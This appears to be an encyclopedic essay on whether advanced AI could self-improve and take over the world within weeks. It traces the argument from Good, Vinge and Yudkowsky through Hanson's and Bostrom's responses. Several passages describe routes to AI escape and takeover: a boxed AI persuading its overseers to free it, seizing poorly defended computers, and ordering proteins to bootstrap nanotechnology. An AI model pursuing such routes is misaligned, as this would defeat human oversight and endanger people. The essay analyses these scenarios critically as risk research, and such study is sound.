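# Would advanced AI change the world almost as soon as it is built? The scenario of self-improvement and takeover within weeks

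## What it means for AI to take effect almost at once

People who study AI risk have long disagreed about how quickly a very capable AI would change the world once it was built. The most extreme answer is a few weeks. In that scenario, a developer trains an AI that is good at AI research, and the AI uses that skill to build a better version of itself. The better version finds the next improvement sooner. After enough rounds, the AI is far more capable than any human, and it takes control of the world before governments or rival companies understand what is happening. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, defended a version of this scenario in 2008 under the name "foom".

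The claim that AI would transform the world within weeks is easy to confuse with two weaker ones, because people who expect large effects within months or a few years may also say "almost immediately". Ajeya Cotra describes a view of each kind in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, measuring change by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. On the view she calls fast, AI that fully automates AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI needs only months, weeks or days more to invent things that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, machines must also take over the physical side of making AI before the self-improvement loop gets going properly, so the change takes years, but it still ends in a world that nobody alive today would recognise. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of AI risk expect neither, and think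 that automated science would be no great event.

Evidence for the weaker claims gives little support to the extreme one, as a simple case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows. In this case, A(t) is the level that AI would reach after t years of purely human research. If help from AI turns this into A(10t), every calendar year brings a decade of progress, but the curve keeps its shape and there is no explosion. The paper calls even this dangerously fast, but three weeks at that pace amount to only about seven months of ordinary research. Proof that AI research will soon run ten times faster would therefore be a strong argument for large effects within a few years, but a weak one for takeover within weeks.

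### Takeoff, threshold and compute

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI that is roughly as able as a human to AI far beyond human ability. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by how long they last, and "fast" and "slow" have that meaning here. Usage varies elsewhere. The LessWrong entry *AI takeoff* groups minutes, days and months together under "hard takeoff", so a person who expects a hard takeoff may hold the extreme claim or the middle one. Others say "slow" when they mean smooth. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage because a smooth takeoff can finish at an earlier date than a sharp one. AI helps with the research throughout a smooth takeoff, but only near the end of a sharp one.

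The mechanism behind a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A model that designs and trains its successor is enough, even if it never rewrites its own code. The loop doesn't necessarily speed up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the AI's skill, progress slows even with AI doing all the work. Writers reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where each round of progress comes faster than the one before. The end of the process is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

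The extreme scenario also relies on a threshold, a level of ability past which self-improvement sustains or accelerates itself. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, from the research group Forethought, describes a gradual handover in which humans drive progress at first, then AI does a growing share of the work, and finally nearly all of it. How long the handover takes is a separate question from how much faster progress is afterwards and whether it keeps accelerating. A handover that took years could still lead to an intelligence explosion. Observers might also have trouble telling that an explosion had begun. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, measurements of the current rate of progress can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the curve.

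Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, counts chips, data centres and electricity as compute. Nobody can build a chip factory in three weeks, so a takeoff that short has to come from better software running on existing machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such a software-only takeoff is plausible, and that the first AI able to automate AI development completely could produce dramatically more advanced AI "within months" on a fixed stock of hardware. This is the middle claim, and it comes from people who take the feedback loop very seriously. They name as an obstacle that training each new generation of AI could take months, which would make it hard to fit many generations into one month.

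### Three delays

A phrase like "within weeks" refers to the time between two events, but the extreme scenario combines several such periods. Improvement time is the time from the threshold to superintelligence. Takeover time is the time from superintelligence to control that humans can no longer reverse. Adoption time is the delay between a working invention and its wide effects on the economy and society.

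The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives separate odds for delays like these. He measures each delay from the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| What has to happen after AGI | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
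| AI could produce a century of new technology in one year, given labs and factories | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |
| Humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

These are one well-read person's guesses, and Alexander calls the numbers in the last row hand-wavy. His median time to genius-level AI is shorter than his median time to adoption, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists while offices are still adopting human-level AI. The last row combines improvement time and takeover time. He gives only a 25% chance to anything under three years, so his odds for a matter of weeks are at most that and presumably far lower.

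An AI can take over within weeks only if it both improves itself and gains control quickly. Suppose an AI crosses the threshold on 1 March and is a superintelligence by 22 March, but then needs eighteen months to gain control because it starts on its developer's servers without money, factories or allies. The takeoff is fast, but this is not takeover within weeks, because control passes only in late September of the following year. In the meantime, other people have the chance to notice, argue, switch things off or build rivals.

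Swapping the two numbers leaves the total unchanged but makes the experience very different. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that takeoff at full speed lasts eighteen months. If an AI at the end of such a takeoff needed three weeks to seize control, the public would see a sudden coup, but anyone who had followed AI research would have seen it coming for a year and a half.

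Those eighteen months also depend on where the count begins. The estimate runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly tracks the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. That period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Cotra points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for less capable AI, so the takeoff they expect afterwards looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

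If anything makes takeover time short, it is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Cotra argues that rapid AI progress could create one, because if a six-month lead in AI translates into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leader can probably impose its will on everyone else. Davidson adds that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to get such an advantage. A short improvement time would therefore tend to shorten takeover time too, which gives the extreme claim some support. But the leader would still have to use its advantage to take control, and that would take an unknown amount of time.

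In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that an AI's capability does not determine its power. Capability is what a system can do when set a task. Power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to and what they let it decide. If they are right, nobody can predict how soon a superintelligence could take over from its capability alone, because the timing also depends on how much access humans have already handed over. They believe humans can keep withholding that access.

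If an AI can gain control only by already running much of the economy and the government, it can't take over until it has been widely adopted, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. An AI that can persuade the few people who stand in its way would not have to wait, and Alexander considers persuasion the easiest route to an early loss of control. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy, so it has next to no effect until an AI with goals of its own suddenly disempowers everybody. Slow adoption offers no protection in that case, and may even remove the warning people would otherwise get.

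### Which event counts as the effect

"Effect" could refer to several different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. They write that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 "may both be correct", because they are forecasting different things.

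Suppose that in the March example the developer releases a product based on the new AI in September of the first year, and growth statistics first change in the fifth. An engineer and an economist could agree on all these dates and still disagree about whether the change was instantaneous. The engineer would say it was, because of the three weeks in March, while the economist would see four years of flat statistics and conclude that this technology, like others, took effect slowly.

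Growth is a particularly late signal. Davidson uses it to measure impact because it goes along with military power and technological progress, but he warns that dangerous capabilities may arrive long before their economic signs. In his model, even an infinite supply of thinking raises output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology are held fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that an AI takeover might happen before growth accelerates at all. Growth is still a sensible thing to time for someone worried about wages, but it could accelerate too late to warn someone worried about losing control.

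In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) proposes timing the point of no return instead, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The outcome would already be fixed, even if the conquest took years. In another, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that no government will slow them down. Takeover time is counted from the arrival of superintelligence, which hasn't happened yet in this second example, so it would be zero or negative.

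In the March example, if rival developers on 22 March are a month from building the same thing and will not listen, Kokotajlo's point of no return has already passed, three weeks into the story and eighteen months before its end. Alexander uses the phrase more strictly, for the point where humans have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. That has not happened on 22 March, because somebody can still shut down the only copy. So even people who agree to time the point of no return may get answers a year and a half apart. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, in which case the point of no return has no single date.

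Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is a critical point after which humans cannot stay in control, and they contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. A bomb test shows clearly whether the project has succeeded, and the use of the bomb helped to end a war quickly. They expect AGI to have no clear moment of arrival and no immediate impact. This is partly compatible with Forethought's argument, because software could improve dramatically in a laboratory within months but take decades to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and that it might cause some sudden jumps in impact even if adoption stayed slow.

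The remaining disagreement is factual. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because it needs data from human society, experience of the physical world, and compute. They also doubt that a lead of a few months would bring lasting dominance, because knowledge of how to build these models spreads quickly between countries. Agreeing on definitions would not settle either point. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions.

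## 1965 to 2008: how the scenario of takeover in weeks arose

The idea of a machine that designs better machines is much older than the claim that such a machine could take over the world within weeks. The British statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965 without a timetable. The timetable came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993 and from Eliezer Yudkowsky between 1996 and 2008. Yudkowsky also added the scenario's single project, its sharp threshold and its route from software to physical power.

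### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who built it and could produce machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

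The argument also needs two premises that Good's famous paragraph leaves unstated. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, the process has to be repeatable, so that the second machine designs a third and the third a fourth. People also have to be able to build the first ultraintelligent machine themselves. Good had defended this second premise three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He guessed that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could, at many times the expense, build one with that of a human baby. A further "small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to match the baby Newton, or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

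None of these premises determines how fast the machines improve. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and that the first design takes a year. If each later design takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 years and end with a machine about 2.6 times as good as the first. If each takes half as long, any number of rounds fits inside two years. Both cases fit Good's premises, but only the second is an intelligence explosion.

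Computer chess shows that rapid growth in what goes into a program need not produce accelerating growth in what it can do, at least on the natural scale for the task. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, plots the playing strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line over more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. This does not test Good's loop, because chess programs did not design their successors.

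Good expected the change to be fast, but he offered no calculation to support this. In a note to the 1962 paper he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred in any science, and he wrote that medicine and other pressing problems would make giant strides every month. He gave dates only for the machine's arrival, which he put at 1978 in the 1962 paper and, more probably than not, within the twentieth century in the later one. An editor of the 1962 volume was less sure about the speed, and added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. That objection still holds up, although the editor's example, psychical research, is dated.

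Good's early picture also lacks a hostile takeover. He accepted that machines might come into conflict, and thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If the Americans and the Russians each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge. He noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

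### Vinge on speed and prevention

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay written for a NASA symposium almost thirty years later, Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought people's existing models of the world would fail at that point.

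Vinge was much more definite than Good about speed. He wrote that the old rules might be thrown out "in the blink of an eye", and that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century. The trigger would probably surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting parameters. He put the time from that moment to a post-human era at "a month or two (or a day or two)". This is recognisably the extreme claim that Yudkowsky made in his own version fifteen years later.

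Vinge argued by analogy. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection can work, whereas humans can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such trials far faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. This is a reason to expect a large acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the change would take days, months or decades. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow. He chose the rise of humankind, which took far longer than two months.

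Vinge wrote that if the Singularity was possible at all, it would happen, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He assumed that governments could not make and enforce a common ban, and he gave no separate argument for that.

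Vinge also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, to confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that speed, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would also fail, because the rules would make it less capable and competition would favour machines without them. He believed people could still influence the starting conditions, and recommended research on combining human and computer abilities as one way to do so.

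By 1998 Vinge was distinguishing "hard" from "soft" takeoffs on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes his ranking of the possibilities by likelihood. He put a very hard takeoff first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software, and put more gradual transitions after that.

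Robin Hanson, later the main critic of Yudkowsky's scenario, complained in the same exchange that Vinge would not defend his opinions about speed. Hanson observed that human progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that computers had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without changing the rate of progress much. The programmer Hal Finney answered that there might be a threshold below which primitive simulation tools, or too little total computing power, contribute almost nothing. Finney's reply explains why faster computers had not sped up progress much, but it also means that nobody could predict the eventual speed from past trends.

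### Yudkowsky's sum

Unlike Good and Vinge, Yudkowsky offered a calculation with a finite answer. His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* opens with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs do the research? (reproduced in Papworth 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*).

Suppose that AIs have just reached human level and that each doubling of their computers' speed takes them two years of work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to 4, so speed would pass any finite level within four years.

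| Doublings completed | Speed of the AIs | Time since human level | Time left in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4× | 3 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 8× | 3 years 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 64× | just over 3 years 11 months | 23 days |
| 10 | 1,024× | 4 years less 34 hours | 34 hours |

Even on its own terms, the calculation puts the end four years after human-level AI, not weeks, and the first doubling alone takes two years. An unlimited number of doublings happen in the last three weeks, but when those weeks begin, the AIs already think more than sixty times as fast as people.

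The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of the AIs' own working time. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the previous one, the series adds up to eight years instead of four. If each needs twice as much, the extra work cancels out the AIs' extra speed, every doubling takes two calendar years, and the series no longer adds up to a finite time. If each needs more than twice as much, progress slows down. The calculation also assumes that research runs exactly as fast as the researchers think. If every new generation of chips needed six months in a factory regardless of how quickly the AIs designed it, no doubling could take less than six months.

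Readers attacked the premises immediately. Eugene Leitl (1996), replying to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, denied that computer power doubled every two years. He thought development came in jumps, memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and chipmakers would soon reach the limits of their process for printing circuits. Computing power kept growing rapidly for many years, so Leitl predicted the end of that growth too early. But he had found the weak point in the argument, because the series depends on the doublings continuing without limit.

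Yudkowsky agreed two years later. In a September 1998 post, he called the calculation an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument". He wrote that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would stay at eighteen months (the figure he used by then) forever, or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he argued that the calculation was too pessimistic about the speed of change, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. He estimated that, with as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow within one hour to one year.

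The top of that range is almost nine thousand times the bottom, and Yudkowsky said it came from an amateur's grasp of the fast technologies involved. So by 1998 he had withdrawn the only calculation behind the claim but kept a shorter timetable than the calculation had given.

In December 2008 Yudkowsky came back to the question in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined that engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to work on computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 that they could use but not take apart. He thought progress in chips would be far from proportional to the speed of these computers, because the engineers do most of the important thinking in their own heads, which a faster computer doesn't speed up. He therefore rejected the predictions that progress would fall back to its 1998 pace in the first case and run ten times faster in the second. The feedback described in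 the 1996 essay would begin only when the researchers themselves ran on the chips.

### The claim of 2008

Yudkowsky gave the scenario its best-known form in a long exchange of blog posts with Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local increase in capability was likely, though not certain, at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and by "local" he meant inside one project rather than across the economy. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including full molecular nanotechnology.

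Anyone who makes this claim has to explain why AI would improve at an ordinary pace for decades and then all at once. Yudkowsky argued that the change would come when AI crossed a threshold. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, both in a book chapter he had drafted by about 2006 and in the 2008 posts.

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In 1942 a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December the team drew out the control rods, and k reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes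 that Fermi let the pile run, growing by a factor of about 16,000.

An excess of 0.06% was enough to double the pile's output in two minutes because each generation lasted only about a tenth of a second. Two minutes held 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is roughly 2. The generations would have been far shorter if a small share of the neutrons did not emerge several seconds late. A pile with the same k that didn't need those late neutrons to sustain its reaction would have doubled its output about every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to control.

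Yudkowsky drew two lessons from the pile. The first was that adding one more layer, by the same work as before, could turn a reaction that died out into one that grew. The second was that the pace of the research was no guide to the pace of the reaction. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of labour, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Someone who watches AI researchers struggle for decades could likewise be badly wrong about what an AI does once it can carry on the research alone.

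The analogy shows that a system can behave in this way, but gives no reason to think that AI is such a system. Fermi could calculate k and predict the critical layer, but nobody in 2008 had an equivalent number for AI, and one reader of the posts asked how much intelligence the critical mass would take. Fission also differs from AI in a way that favours slower change in AI. Splitting one nucleus does not make the next harder to split, at least until the fuel runs down, while one discovery in AI may well leave only harder ones to make. An AI could therefore pass k = 1 and then fall back below it. Researchers have since tried to test whether the loop would sustain itself by fitting growth models to data on software progress.

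### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky also argued, separately from his analogy to a nuclear pile, that progress is naturally uneven, and he named several ways a small step can have a disproportionate effect.

A cascade is a series of developments in which each makes the next possible. His example was the human brain. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, although the two species share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. He guessed that an improved ability to model other minds led to better models of one's own, that these led to language, and that language led to a kind of politics that rewarded cleverness even more. The series never started in the chimpanzee line. He presented the order of events as speculation.

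In a cycle, a process produces more of what drives it, as fission releases neutrons that cause more fission. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Recursion is stronger than any of these because it improves whatever makes the improvements. An AI that improves its own methods of thought begins the next round as a better researcher, whereas a neutron only starts another fission of the same kind.

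The historical part of this argument is reasonably strong. Brains and calculus did have effects out of proportion to the steps that produced them. But the cascade in human evolution took millions of years and calculus took generations to spread, so the examples support the idea that ability can jump without showing how long a jump takes.

Yudkowsky expected the speed to come from recursion. He pointed out that natural selection built human brains, and brains built science and technology, but science had not yet rebuilt the brain, so people today make their discoveries with much the same brain as ten thousand years ago. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would use each improvement to help make the next. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings rise in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds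 with it, earnings grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt).

He then argued that a chain of such processes, once it feeds back into itself, should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM". He thought progress at a pace comfortable for humans was very unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

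This is the central step in his case for a timescale of weeks, and the bond example doesn't support it. At 5% a year, a fully reinvested bond takes about fourteen years to double. Its growth is exponential, but it neither peters out nor explodes, and any human can keep up with it. The outcome depends on m, the strength of the feedback, and Yudkowsky gives no value for m. He had given a reason to doubt that AI progress would keep its old pace once AI began improving itself, but he had not shown that the new pace would be measured in weeks.

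Readers raised further objections under the original posts. Some said the loop was not new, because cultural evolution and sexual selection had already fed the results of intelligence back into intelligence, and better computers already helped to design better computers. Another reader argued that if feedback amplifies every small irregularity, the honest forecast is "I don't know what will happen", and there is no basis for calling a soft takeoff unlikely. A third agreed that events would eventually become too fast for humans, but argued that people might see the explosion coming for years or decades if it could not start until an AI was good enough to rewrite a textbook on AI.

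### Why a single project

Vinge's favourite scenario in 1998 was a hard takeoff spread finely across many machines. Yudkowsky instead expected one project to pull away from all the others. Several of his reasons appear in comments on Hanson's early posts (Hanson and Yudkowsky). One is that competitors with very different designs vary more in how well they do. Another is that a project whose output quickly becomes its own input can compound a small lead. A third is that projects have less reason to share what they find if they see themselves in a race for a single prize or hold different values.

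He also mentioned that the first AI could take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against later AIs, so that no later AI could have them. Those computers are an early example of what writers on takeoff call an overhang, a stock of unused resources, usually compute, that a new AI could exploit at once.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but no takeover followed. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the tools made people somewhat more productive but left the tool-builders' minds unchanged.

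He did argue for a single project, but much of that argument depends on a fast takeoff. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of its nearest rival. A three-week takeoff would end before the rival started, whereas in an eighteen-month takeoff the rival would start with the leader still seventeen months from finishing, which leaves plenty of time to copy, steal or hire. Anyone who doubts that takeoff would last only weeks therefore has less reason to accept the argument for a single project. Hanson developed his own objections to both the speed and the single project during and after the debate.

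### From software to physical power

In the 2008 scenario, the AI gains power through molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines and materials molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might get this technology by designing proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, and ordering them over the internet from commercial laboratories that delivered within 72 hours. The proteins would help to make simple molecular machines, which would make better ones, until the AI could manufacture things without human workers.

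Custom proteins were in fact on sale, and there were people and firms who would carry out physical work for a customer they had never met. This part of the scenario therefore holds up well against the objection that a program has no hands.

The next step, in which the AI works out what to order, was largely an assumption. The AI would have to predict how new molecules behave with very little experiment. Each delivery takes three days, so an AI that waited for each result before placing its next order could complete only seven rounds in three weeks. If the work needed a hundred rounds in sequence, the deliveries alone would take three hundred days. The AI could run many experiments in parallel, but it could not learn from a batch before that batch arrived. The scenario can happen within weeks only if superhuman thought replaces nearly all of the trial and error that human engineers need. Since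 even one order takes days, the "hours" in Yudkowsky's phrase can only describe the time the AI takes to improve itself.

Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for the claim that the nanotechnology was feasible. In his 1998 post, he wrote that he was no authority on the subject and that Drexler had assured him of the existence of fast infrastructure. Drexler was a respectable source, but no one had built such machines, and an argument about AI could not show that they would work or how fast they would multiply.

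In the last step of the scenario, the AI uses its superior technology to take control over people. Its technology would be decades ahead of everyone else's, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage. But when Hanson called any competitor that came to dominate the rest "unfriendly", Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than all others could still leave people alone. Whether it did would depend on its final goals.

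## 2008 to 2014: Hanson's objections and Bostrom's equation

The economist Robin Hanson, who had a long exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008, agreed with him that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

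### Hanson's case and Yudkowsky's answers

Hanson started from economic history. By his count, at most three bursts of innovation have caused large, lasting changes in the growth rate of the world economy. He treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the best guides to the arrival of AI. Farming and industry spread across whole economies, and no single inventor owned the result.

Hanson still thought change could be fast. He thought the next jump might bring an economy that doubles every month, which would grow by about 60% in three weeks and about 4,000-fold in a year. But he expected a great many firms and countries to grow together.

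Yudkowsky replied that Hanson should have plotted output against the quality of the process that produces it, not against time. That process had hardly changed so far, he argued, but recursion would change it. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. For an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people, a doubling time of a month seemed far too slow to him. He saw no reason why one trend line should predict the same doubling time for both inventions, which is a good objection to relying on the trend alone.

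He also argued that some events have no precedent to extrapolate from. Before the first self-copying molecule, an observer could have watched the universe for billions of years without seeing any reason to expect squirrels. Predicting such an event requires reasoning from causes. A chemist who knows how the poison in hemlock acts on nerves, for example, could predict Socrates' death without ever having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky, however, had no theory of minds that had been tested like the chemist's theory of nerves. Hanson made a similar objection, pointing out that thousands of researchers had checked the economists' concepts over decades, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out for himself.

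Hanson next argued that innovations leak to competitors. The leader's advantage shrinks, he said, when competitors can see each other's work, share technical standards or buy their inputs from one another. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information had become much leakier. To show what a large lead would require, he imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools secret and uses them only to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

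Yudkowsky accepted the list, but added conditions under which AI projects would share little. He also pointed out that the first self-copying molecule didn't have to trade improvements, because nothing else was improving. An AI that was far ahead might be in a similar position. But the molecule had no rivals, and Hanson was asking how a project gets that far ahead while its rivals watch and copy it.

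Hanson also doubted that a few insights could carry a small team far. He didn't think Douglas Engelbart's team would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because most tools also need thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users collects over years. Yudkowsky answered that people overlook how much the brain contributes, since telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not make them scientists. He added that a few structural changes in evolution, such as cells, DNA and sex, opened new eras even though each was far simpler than the anatomy of a cat.

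The chimpanzees show that content is useless without a mind that can use it. But Yudkowsky also held that people ten thousand years ago had much the same brain as people today. If so, nearly all the difference between their technology and ours comes from accumulated content, which supports Hanson. A better mind might collect that content faster, though neither man could say how much.

Finally, Hanson thought one small team very unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the quality of the search matters more than the resources behind it. If someone had replaced several tons of the earliest life with a few dozen modern cells, the total mass of life would have shrunk, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years. The example shows that something tiny can overtake something huge, but the modern cells have their advantage because they contain the results of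 billions of years of improvement. A small AI project would need another source for such a lead.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The debate left open how much extra ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The AI can make its brain larger or faster, or improve its methods of thought. He described what would follow if the returns were low, moderate or high.

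If returns are low, self-improvement soon stalls. Suppose improvement grows only with the base-10 logarithm of the work done, so that a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement. If the AI adds those 6 units to its next effort, 1,000,006 units of work yield 6.000003. Engineers might then build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it achieves much less than he did, because his generation had already made the easier discoveries. Millions of copies would achieve only a little more than one.

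With moderate returns, AI behaves like today's economy, in which clever people reinvest their gains and output grows exponentially. Growth speeds up as AIs take over more of the work, but no single AI accounts for more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

If returns are high and the AI can reinvest quickly, its ability explodes. Rewriting its own software or acquiring more existing computers helps it almost at once. For a takeoff to last only weeks, these quick improvements must make the AI capable enough to build better hardware by some method much faster than a chip factory.

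Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. If every step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not need ten times as long. He added that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains, whereas an AI could enlarge its own.

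The fossil record is evidence against steeply falling returns, at least up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about returns above that level, or about engineering, because the steps that were hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for engineers. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve. Yudkowsky discussed both problems and called his summary of the fossil evidence "incredibly oversimplified". He presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

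### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, published a year later, Bostrom compressed the same problem into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Thorstad (2024) explains the two terms in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality, so a brilliant researcher counts for more than a mediocre one. Recalcitrance is the optimisation power needed to add one unit of intelligence at the current level. The rate of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so doubling recalcitrance halves it.

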